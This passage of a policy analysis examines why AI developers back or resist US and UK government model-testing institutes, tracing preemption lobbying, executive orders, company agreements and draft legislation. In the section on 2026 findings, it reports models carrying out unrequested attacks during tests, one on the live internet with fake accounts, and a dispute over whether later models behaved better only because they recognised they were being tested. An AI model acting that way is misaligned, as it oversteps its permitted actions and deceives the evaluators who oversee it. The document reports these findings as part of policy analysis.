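The developers welcomed the plan, mostly for other reasons. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called it "quite impressive at removing obstacles" to investment in Axios' *Inside the AI race*, a conversation that Meta paid to publish. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised the infrastructure plans and the stronger safety testing, and asked for transparency rules as a next step. When the White House asked in the autumn which regulations were holding AI back, Lehane (2025) wrote for OpenAI again. He proposed that the country add 100 gigawatts of energy capacity a year. The last of his four main requests was for the government to continue ensuring that frontier systems protect national security, partly by having federal agencies adopt them.

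### Whose weaknesses reach the public

The developers kept giving the institute access after the government and the institute's name changed. On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the American and British testers. OpenAI reported that the American testers had found two new security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic wrote that the testers' attacks had led it to redesign some of its safeguards.

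This is decent evidence of support. Both companies publicly credited the institute with finding faults in their products when they could have let the agreements lapse quietly. But they had already fixed the faults, and they chose the timing and wording. A company that announces a weakness and its repair on the same day usually looks careful, and it would look worse if a government report announced the weakness first.

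The Action Plan called for publishing evaluations of Chinese models but did not call for publishing evaluations of American ones. Suppose the institute finds that a jailbreak works 40% of the time on an American model and 90% of the time on a Chinese one. If it tells the American developer privately and publishes only the Chinese result, a hospital choosing between the two models would learn that the Chinese one is easy to misuse, but not that the same jailbreak works on the American one 40% of the time.

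The institute has good security reasons to study Chinese models, since Americans can download many of them and their developers have no agreement with the institute. The arrangement also suits the institute's American partners well, because they get private help with their own faults and publicity about their competitors' faults. This may make them more eager to protect the institute's existence and funding. Their support under these conditions is weak evidence of how they would react to a critical public report on one of their own models.

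Selective publication could also hurt them abroad. Foreign governments might start to treat the institute as a promoter of American products. They would then be less likely to accept its tests in place of their own, which Google wanted them to do.

### The ten-year bar

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. It set no federal safety standard to replace them and gave the institute nothing.

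OpenAI's Sam Altman had told the Senate Commerce Committee two weeks earlier that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the bar. All four had signed the coalition's October 2024 letter supporting the institute. The trade association TechNet (2025) had taken a slightly different position in March, asking for a moratorium on state laws about frontier development only "until national standards are adopted".

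Anthropic opposed the bar. In the New York Times on 5 June, Dario Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks. He accepted that this law, once passed, could supersede state laws. OpenAI had offered voluntary testing in exchange for relief from state laws, and the companies behind the reported lobbying were ready to accept that relief without either voluntary testing or a federal rule.

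The reported lobbying doesn't show that these companies had stopped caring about the institute, since a company can want both an institute and a bar on state laws. The bill also limited what anyone could ask for, because the Senate was using a budget procedure that excludes provisions without a real effect on federal spending or revenue. Senators tied the bar to federal broadband money partly for that reason, and the same rules would have made it hard to add a statute for the institute. But if the companies had seen testing and the bar as a package, they had a good reason to withhold support for the bar until Congress offered both, and the reported lobbying suggests that at least four didn't withhold it.

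The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the bar, after a compromise between Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, collapsed. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since Cruz, who had championed the bar, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail. Still, the vote showed that preemption would be difficult to pass on its own, which should have made the institute more useful as a bargaining chip.

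OpenAI behaved roughly as this predicts. In August it wrote to Governor Newsom, who was considering SB 53, a new California bill on frontier models. It suggested that the state treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European code of practice. OpenAI had failed to get preemption from Congress and was now seeking a similar effect from a state, again with a federal agreement as the condition. It already had such an agreement, so it could easily meet the condition, but the proposal still gave it a continuing reason to want a federal body to sign with.

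Trade groups mostly kept attacking state laws. In October NetChoice (2025), whose members include Google and Meta, condemned a "50-state patchwork", and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) counted more than 1,100 state bills that year. Both were answering a question about burdensome regulation, so we shouldn't expect them to discuss the institute.

Political spending is better evidence of priorities than a consultation response. In August the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped start Leading the Future, a group that raises money to influence elections and favours a single national AI policy over differing state laws. It began with more than $100 million, about ten times the institute's yearly allocation. Brockman gave as an individual, not on OpenAI's behalf. The following month Meta set up its own election fund to oppose state rules it disliked.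 Nobody publicly spent a comparable amount on the institute's behalf in 2025.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, shortly before Newsom signed it. The law makes large frontier developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In October David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused the company of "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering. By the end of the year, Anthropic had thus accepted some political harm for its views on state laws and federal rules. But the administration wasn't trying to close the institute by then, so no company had to risk anything to defend it.

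### The December order

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn with the annual defence bill, and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed:

1. the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court;
2. the Commerce Department to identify state laws that it considered onerous, and to withhold some broadband funds from the states that had them;
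3. federal communications and trade regulators to consider whether their own powers could displace state rules;
4. White House advisers to recommend a law that would set a uniform federal policy and override conflicting state laws.

The order gave the institute no role in any of this, and developers could benefit from a successful lawsuit against a state even if they had never submitted a model for testing. In the formula's terms, the order raised the chance of relief without an institute, which made the institute less valuable to companies that wanted it mainly for preemption.

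It probably didn't reduce that value much. A president can't cancel state laws by order, as OpenAI's footnote about an act of Congress implied. The task force would have to win its cases one at a time, and its legal argument would be weak wherever Congress had passed no law that conflicted with the state's. A developer that wanted reliable relief from state laws still needed legislation, and the Senate had just refused to pass preemption with nothing attached. That left room for a bargain over federal testing in the bills of 2026.

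## Britain, 2023 to 2026: the same companies with no state laws to escape

Britain has a voluntary testing institute much like the American one, and mostly the same companies submit models to it. Britain has no states like California or Illinois passing their own AI laws, so developers can't offer testing there in exchange for relief from such laws. If developers wanted government testing only for that relief, we would expect them to have ignored the UK institute. Most of them cooperated with it, though some were slow to start and two later released models that it hadn't tested.

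### What the companies promised at Bletchley

The British promises began a month before the White House commitments. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models, according to Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*.

On 2 November Sunak hosted political leaders and AI companies at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's existing "privileged access" to their models.

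The text published that day is much weaker. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, "recognised the importance" of working together on testing. They accepted that someone should assess new models before and after release. No company promised to hand over a particular model, to do so by a set date, or to wait for the results.

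The text also gave each government the main role in testing models developed in its own country. It said this didn't affect the responsibilities of governments where companies deploy their models, but it left Britain in a weak position because American companies develop most of the models that the UK institute wanted to test. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google.

### A slow start

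By February 2024 the companies were asking how long the tests would take and what would happen if the UK institute found a fault, according to a Financial Times story that China Daily relayed. People close to the companies pointed out that no law required developers to change or delay a product over the tests, and urged the institute to work faster. The British government said it would expect developers to act on any risks before launch, according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. Google DeepMind confirmed that it was working with the institute, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

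In April, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all released models without giving the institute access first, and that only Google DeepMind had provided it. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, summarised the story and the companies' replies in its newsletter:

- Jack Clark of Anthropic, which had just released Claude 3, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".
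- Meta's spokesperson argued that Meta was an American company and should only have to comply with American regulations.
- People at other developers worried that testers might leak trade secrets or slow down releases.

The newsletter treated this as a broken promise. Some readers disagreed, suspecting that the only agreement was the vague text from Bletchley. I think they were right about what the companies had promised in writing, but the companies may have told Sunak more in private. None of the replies denied that a promise existed, though that would have been the easiest defence.

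The press reports may also have been incomplete. The institute said in its third progress report that it had begun pre-deployment testing for companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to techUK's *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*. That is hard to reconcile with Politico's account of Anthropic. The institute may have counted preparatory work, or Politico may have missed a test of something Anthropic hadn't released.

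### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and after

Two months after Clark's remark, Anthropic let the UK institute test a "near-final" version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The institute shared its results with its American counterpart under an agreement between the two, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*. Anthropic's policy didn't require its full set of safety tests, because the increase in effective computing power was too small. The company said it had tested anyway, citing its voluntary commitments to the White House, the G7 and a summit in Seoul. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called sharing the model a rare move and understood it to be only the second model that any developer had submitted.

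The pace then increased. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that the institute had tested 16 models by November 2024, including one from OpenAI. That total probably includes models already on sale, so it doesn't show how often developers gave access before release.

The number of models tested is also a poor measure of how thorough the tests were. Evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that current evaluation practices suited companies' interests better than those of the public or regulators. The institute's *Safety first?* adds that testers who don't know what a model was trained on will struggle to tell whether it has dangerous abilities nobody has looked for.

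In March 2025, Google DeepMind, which had been the most cooperative developer in early 2024, released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving the institute access, as TIME confirmed that August in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. Google DeepMind told the magazine that it had shared the model with the institute, but it must have done so after the release. The lawmakers had signed a letter from the activist group PauseAI U.K. that called the release "a dangerous precedent". As with Bletchley, nobody could enforce the pledge, so the main penalty was embarrassment.

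### Four agreements and what Britain offered

Britain later signed wider agreements with four developers, none of them legally binding. Three are memoranda between a company and the technology ministry, and the fourth is a research partnership between Microsoft and the institute.

| | Date | Work with the UK institute | What else the government offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 February 2025 | continued research on AI's capabilities and security risks | joint work on how citizens find government information and services online |
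| OpenAI | 21 July 2025 | possibly a new programme for sharing technical information | possible projects in justice, defence and education; a possible role in AI Growth Zones |
| Google DeepMind | 11 December 2025, for 36 months | priority access to its frontier models, and joint research | exploring a "Gemini for Government" product; cooperation on automated laboratories |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | methods for testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards; research on chatbots in sensitive situations | nothing in the announcement |

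AI Growth Zones are areas where the government wants to speed up the building of data centres.

None of these documents offers a company public money or government computing power. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) leave future purchasing decisions open. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) goes further and rules out any advantage or disadvantage in competitions for government contracts. The government instead expected companies to invest in Britain. When it announced the Google DeepMind agreement, the UK government (2025) claimed that a technology pact with the United States had helped secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November alone.

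The government did offer a closer relationship with a very large customer. It later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, its website, and Anthropic said the project built on the company's memorandum. The memorandum gave Anthropic no formal preference, but a company that has spent months talking to officials about public services will probably understand what they want better than its rivals do. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested a less comfortable motive, that regulators who depend on a company's tools may favour it in policy decisions. The article gave no evidence that this had happened.

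These deals are weak evidence of why developers accept testing. OpenAI's memorandum lists work with the institute last, after economic growth, adoption and infrastructure. OpenAI (2025) presented the agreement mainly as a way to deliver growth. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had given the institute models to test long before they signed any agreement about public services.

Microsoft's agreement is easier to interpret because it offered no wider deal. Besides public trust, Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* gives one main reason for working with both institutes, which is that only they and their partner agencies have the expertise needed to test for national security risks. This is a company's public account of its own motives, so we should discount it somewhat. But UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*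 describes the same research programme and mentions no commercial benefit. OpenAI and Microsoft had also joined the Alignment Project, a British-led research coalition, in February 2026 (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026).

### More money, and no statute either

According to Associated Press figures, the UK institute has about $80 million a year, eight times as much as the American one. With that money it can hire more specialists and build tests that companies don't already have, so it can offer developers more in return for access than the American institute can.

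The British government has also wanted the institute for its own reasons. At the launch, Sunak committed to investing in AI safety for the rest of the decade, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. His party lost power in 2024, and the Labour government that followed kept the institute. A Bloomberg story, published by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, described the institute as central to Britain's attempt to keep a foothold in AI. The institute therefore did not need companies to lobby for it to survive the change of government.

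UK AISI's legal position is no stronger than that of its American counterpart, though. It describes itself as a directorate of a government department, and no act of Parliament protects it. Ministers renamed it in 2025 and could reorganise or close it in the same way.

In early 2024 Sunak's government said it planned "targeted, binding requirements" for frontier developers. After the election, Labour promised legislation to put the institute on a statutory footing. Hersey reported that this would make it easier to work with more companies. The bill never came, and the government's update on AI of 7 September 2026 didn't list one. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill.

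Developers said little in public about whether British tests should be binding. The clearest statement is Meta's reply in April 2024, which amounts to a refusal to accept any British rules. In October 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that Britain was well placed to lead on AI. Bloomberg took him to mean global regulation, while *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express referred to "safety guidelines", which would require much less of Microsoft. He did not ask for compulsory tests in either account.

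### Unwelcome findings in 2026

In August and September 2026 the UK institute published findings that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out attacks during tests without being asked to. Mythos 5 had done so on the live internet, which made the first report a serious embarrassment for Anthropic.

Anthropic replied that testers had deliberately removed the model's safeguards and given it internet access, according to *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. Anthropic also said it was investigating and would do further safety work with independent evaluators. The context is fair to mention, but it doesn't rebut the finding, since testing without safeguards is normal practice.

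By October, Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of better training or because they had realised they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The first explanation is better for a developer's reputation, and the second would cast doubt on most of its safety results. This is a real scientific dispute, and a company that accepts a finding while arguing about its cause is behaving reasonably well.

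Press coverage is less clear about OpenAI's reaction to the September finding, but the company had let the institute test Astra before release, which made the finding possible.

### Access withdrawn, and restored

On 1 September, shortly after the report on Mythos 5, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Retaliation is a natural suspicion, especially since Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

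Pressure from Washington is probably the better explanation. In June the American government had temporarily stopped foreign users from getting Anthropic's latest models. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1, and said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted an official explaining that this was "Because they're American companies". Meta had made nearly the same argument in 2024.

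The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is a little hard to reconcile with *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which reported that the institute tested Astra before release in early September. American officials may have reviewed Astra first.

Anthropic appears to have complied. Both it and OpenAI declined to comment on the request, though Anthropic said it was working with the American government to expand access to international partners. Neither company seems to have objected in public. Objecting would have been especially risky for Anthropic, because the White House had shown in June that it could cut off the company's foreign customers.

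Most of the visible effort to restore access came from British ministers. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied the Americans, and on 12 October he announced that the institute would again get models before release. It was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, so some companies may have helped in private.

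Narayan said that a country relying on other people's technology can't assume any arrangement is permanent, though he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models, The Indian Express reported. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a single set of global standards for frontier AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, so the two governments could easily disagree over access again.

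### What the British case says about motive

Developers gave models to the UK institute for three years with no prospect of preemption in Britain, so they must have had at least one other reason. Four reasons seem plausible.

Expertise is probably the best-supported explanation. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI credited the testers with finding faults, and UK AISI wrote that both companies had given it in-depth access, including tools and safeguard details that they don't publish. A company that wanted only good publicity could have offered much shallower access.

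Developers may also have agreed to testing because it was an easy way to discourage a law, which would be a British version of the preemption motive. A developer that cooperates voluntarily can tell Parliament that compulsion is unnecessary. The timing partly supports this explanation, since access improved in 2024 while both main parties were talking about binding rules. But Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed new agreements in 2025 and 2026, when the bill had made no visible progress. Either the threat of a law mattered less than it seemed to, or a distant threat was enough to motivate them.

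The prospect of government business might explain some of the cooperation since 2025, but it can't easily explain the tests of 2023 and 2024.

Finally, Britain is an imperfect comparison because a developer that wanted something from American officials could have earned some goodwill by cooperating with their closest partner. The UK institute shared its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American institute in June 2024, two months before Anthropic signed its American memorandum.

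The cost of cooperating also matters. Suppose British testers get a model at the start of a developer's own three weeks of final checks and finish within that time. The test takes some engineers' time but doesn't delay the release. If the testers ask for two more weeks, and the model would bring in $50 million a week, the delay costs the developer $100 million. The British record is consistent with a company that supports testing when it costs almost nothing and cooperates less reliably when it costs more, although Google DeepMind's reasons for skipping the pre-deployment test of Gemini 2.5 Pro aren't public.

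All of this concerns whether companies will submit to tests, which is easier than defending the testers. Britain's government paid for its institute and wanted to keep it, so the companies seldom had to defend it. The one clear exception came in September 2026, when the companies' own government threatened the institute's access.

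## January to July 2026: more testing, and a price for supporting it

At the start of 2026 the US institute had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By July three more developers had signed, but the institute had lost two directors, and the White House had put other agencies in charge of a new review process. Developers had also seen that officials could force a model off the market within days.

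### Anthropic, the Pentagon and Mythos

In March, after Anthropic refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers the government considers a security danger. Tom's Hardware reported that President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth outlined a six-month phase-out of the company's tools across the government. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits over the dispute were still open in May.

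This quarrel was about weapons, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would make sacrifices to defend the institute. But it made any association with Anthropic a political liability, including for people at the institute.

The administration also had a reason to repair relations with Anthropic. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities on their own and at scale. Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, described this as the catalyst for a shift in the administration's thinking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was receptive to his concerns and helped reopen contact with the company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by 29 April the White House was drafting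 guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation and use Mythos.

### A director for four days

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the institute. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to take the job. Officials pushed him out after four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that Tom's Hardware relayed.

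The Commerce Department described it more mildly. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department had picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded, and that an official had thanked him for his willingness to serve. The replacement was Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

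Anthropic's rivals could fairly have objected to Burns, because companies send the institute unreleased models without safeguards and some rivals might not have wanted a recent Anthropic researcher to see theirs. Giving up his equity removed his financial interest, though perhaps not every rival's worry. But the reported reason was the White House's quarrel with one company, which is worse for the institute's independence than a general rule against hiring from developers would have been.

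It is unclear whether any developer defended Burns. A public defence from Anthropic might have reinforced the suspicion that he was loyal to the company. OpenAI was probably better placed to vouch for him, because it had also employed him and wasn't in open conflict with the White House. Either company could have defended him privately without any public record.

Fall also left quickly. He resigned in July, less than three months after his appointment, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the institute, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* described his departure as part of a longer run of turnover at the institute. A developer that signed an agreement in early May was dealing with different leadership by late July.

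### The agreements of 5 May

The institute announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Their scope is much the same as that of the 2024 agreements, and they allow classified testing. NIST said the parties had drafted them with enough flexibility to respond quickly to advances in AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic also renegotiated their 2024 agreements to reflect Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Tom's Hardware counted all five major American frontier developers as participants, but did not include Meta among the five.

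Anthropic's decision to renegotiate is decent evidence that it supports testing. The agreement was voluntary, so the company could easily have left, but it kept giving its models to one part of a government that was trying to remove its products from the rest. It also had a selfish reason to stay, because the institute was one of its few friendly channels into the administration.

The timing of the three new agreements suggests another motive. On 4 May, the day before the announcement, news reports said that the administration was considering making reviews of models compulsory before release. A company facing that prospect would want to show that voluntary testing already worked. But the companies had presumably been negotiating for some time, so they may have agreed to sign before they knew of the plan.

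More partners also meant more work for an institute with $10 million a year. If each of the five developers released three major models a year, the institute would have to test 15, with less than $700,000 for each even if it did nothing else. This is one reason a developer that wants quick tests should also want a larger institute.

### The June order, and 90 days against 14

The White House dropped its first draft of an order in May, after weeks of internal conflict. Trump signed a smaller one, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June, without the usual livestream or ceremony, The Next Web reported. The length of the government's early access shrank between the two versions:

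- the May draft allowed up to 90 days;
- some industry officials wanted 14;
- the signed order allows up to 30.

These figures come from *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. BGR explains that the 30 days run before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners. If a developer expected to earn $50 million a week from a model and couldn't sell it during the review, a 90-day wait would cost about $640 million, a 30-day wait about $210 million, and a 14-day wait $100 million. The cost would be lower if the government did its review during the developer's own final checks.

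The law firm Pillsbury noted that the White House had reportedly edited the order to meet industry concerns. This is fairly good evidence that companies resist long testing periods. They had signed agreements that let the government test their models, but when a draft order set a long testing period, some of them pushed to shorten it. They may have sincerely thought two weeks was long enough. BGR didn't name the officials, so we can't tell which developers they worked for.

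The order also changed who does the testing. According to the Office of Senator Budd (2026), it told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build the classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Those agencies also decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. BGR found that the Commerce Secretary, who oversees the institute, was added to the consultation process only in the signed version.

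Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June, after news that the institute had to stop publishing its findings. He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let the institute continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. He called the institute a trusted resource for America's leading developers. His main example of useful publication was the institute's work on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the kind of publication least likely to hurt an American company.

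### Fable goes offline

The voluntary order was ten days old when the government acted against Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) gives this sequence:

1. In late May or early June the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls, which restrict who abroad can use a product. The White House said that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party.
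2. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Bessent. He was worried that users could jailbreak Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful models.
3. On Friday night the government imposed strict export controls, and Anthropic took both models offline entirely.
4. On Monday 15 June Commerce officials planned to meet three senior technical staff from Anthropic. The company also had meetings planned with the CIA and the White House science adviser.

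The two sides disagreed about almost everything else. An administration official said Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and had released the model anyway. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A source close to the company said it had not needed the threat to withdraw access from the foreign customer, a global telecommunications company. In *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Sy and Hudgins called the government's move unprecedented.

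Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order, although the order imposed no legal duty. A developer watching this would reasonably conclude that the review was legally voluntary but dangerous to refuse. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, had already suggested a milder version of this outcome, in which the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

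Amazon signed both coalition letters supporting the institute in 2024, but when it worried about a specific model, its chief executive, Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Bessent. Jassy or his staff may also have told the institute, but he evidently thought Bessent could get something done.

### Would a predictable tester be worth more now?

Before June a developer could think of government testing mainly as a source of reputation and expertise. After Fable, it could also think of testing as insurance. If the institute has already examined a model and told other agencies what it found, officials may be less likely to panic over a telephone call. We can write the condition for buying this insurance as

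(q₀ − q₁) × C > D,

where C is the cost of a sudden shutdown, q₀ is the chance of one without a test, q₁ is the chance after a test, and D is what the test costs in delay. Suppose a shutdown lasts four weeks and costs $200 million, and testing cuts the chance from 20% to 5%. The test is then worth $30 million. That is plenty if the testers work during the developer's own final checks, but not if they add a week to the schedule at $50 million.

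q₁ is the hardest part to estimate. Anthropic says it had the government's approval and lost its models anyway. If that's right, a favourable view from one part of the government didn't bind the others, and q₁ was about as high as q₀. A test might even raise the risk. Perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible, as Axios noted, so a good tester will nearly always find a weakness, and the tester's report could give a nervous official grounds to act.

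A predictable tester is therefore more useful to companies only if the government also decides in advance which findings justify action and who may take it. This gives developers a reason to want the institute, or the law, to limit what other officials can do to them, a kind of power that the 2024 letters left out. They could support this without wanting either to have more power over their own releases.

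### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published the most detailed request for such a system, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), just before the Fable intervention. It is dated 2 June, the same date as the order, and came out the next day.

It asks Congress to make the institute permanent, with clear legal authority and "sufficient funding", but gives no figure. The director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another Cabinet-level official. The institute would get access to classified computers and flexible hiring rules like those of the federal programme that subsidises chip factories.

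OpenAI then went further than any developer had in the 2024 letters. Once the institute has the expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. The conditions matter a lot:

- The institute could recommend fixes, but could not approve or block a release.
- The law would set a deadline for each evaluation. If the institute missed it for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.
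- New versions of a model would need another evaluation only above set thresholds.
- Developers would have to publish the findings and how they had responded to them.
- Developers could also show their models to other outside testers, before the institute's review or alongside it.

The deadline is reasonable, because a backlog in a small office shouldn't stop an industry, but it makes the testing requirement depend on the institute's budget. Suppose the law allows 30 days and the institute can test four models at a time. If six arrive in the same month, two reach the public untested without anyone breaking a rule. To its credit, OpenAI asked for funding as well as the deadline, but Congress could easily pass the deadline and then appropriate too little money. A developer that privately disliked testing would be happy with that result.

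The disclosure rule would have weakened the effect of the White House's June instruction to stop publishing, because developers would have had a legal duty to publish the findings. But the developer would write the summary, and the institute couldn't publicly correct a misleading one if the White House had silenced it. The blueprint calls for independent technical advice, but it doesn't protect the director from dismissal or the staff from instructions on what to publish. Moving the director closer to the Cabinet could make political interference easier.

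OpenAI's newsletter *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* said the company did not want "a regulator that approves or blocks deployments". OpenAI therefore rejected one of the four things a company might defend, the power to stop a release, but supported the other three (the testing body's existence, its funding and its power to require tests).

Under the blueprint, federal agencies would have to keep frontier systems off government-owned devices unless the systems had gone through a recognised safety evaluation, and could not buy products that relied on unevaluated frontier models for sensitive work. This creates a commercial reason to value the institute, regardless of public opinion. OpenAI would lose little because its models already go through government tests, while developers with no testing arrangement, including Chinese ones, would be shut out of some federal contracts. A company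 would benefit from taking a test even if it did badly, because the blueprint asks only that systems undergo an evaluation.

In return for the framework, Congress would preempt state laws on the same frontier safety risks. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism" because the federal rules would build on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still legislate on subjects such as electricity and the protection of young people. In March 2025 OpenAI had offered voluntary testing in exchange for relief limited to cooperating companies. The new version is better for the public because the duties would come first and would bind every large developer. OpenAI also sought less protection from liability. It wrote that the law should not provide "blanket safe harbors", a few weeks after it had disowned the safe harbor in the Illinois bill.

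The blueprint describes the June order as an important step forward and doesn't mention the NSA by name. But the blueprint makes the institute the government's primary body for frontier AI safety, and has the security agencies lend it staff and data. That is close to the reverse of the order, under which the NSA and two other agencies run the tests and the institute has a peripheral role. Companies can plan more easily around a civilian body that publishes methods and answers their questions than around an intelligence agency that decides when to share a result. The preference for the institute therefore fits the insurance motive well, but it also fits a sincere belief that civilian agencies should lead.

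### The June draft: the institute in law, for three years

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. Its section on the institute, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is more generous than anything Congress considered in 2024. It would establish the institute by statute under its 2025 name and authorize $100 million a year for three years. That is ten times its current allocation and more than Britain spends on its own institute. The draft would also:

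- let the institute charge fees to large developers and to private auditors, and spend the money without a new vote in Congress;
- let the Commerce Secretary pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary;
- include the director in any White House process on AI policy, and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

The fees could protect the institute from a hostile appropriations committee. They would also make developers one of its sources of income. A company that pays for an office usually wants it to work quickly, but may also expect favorable treatment.

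The section on the institute had familiar weaknesses. It would expire three years after enactment. Information that a company gave the institute would be confidential unless the company agreed to publication, and no government could use it to regulate the activity it described, much as in the 2024 House bill. The director would have to evaluate American and foreign systems, but the section does not require developers to submit models. Private auditors, called independent verification organizations, would carry out the compulsory checks, and the institute would license, supervise and discipline them.

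The draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defines development to include evaluating a model before release and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds, so a state couldn't require its own pre-release tests. General laws, common-law claims and rules on how people use AI would still apply. The preemption would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

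The matching expiry dates could have given developers a recurring reason to support the institute. Those that wanted to keep state laws away would have had to go back to Congress in about 2029, and a renewal bill would have been an obvious place to extend the institute too. The draft did not guarantee that Congress would renew both.

### The FRONTIER Act: the institute disappears

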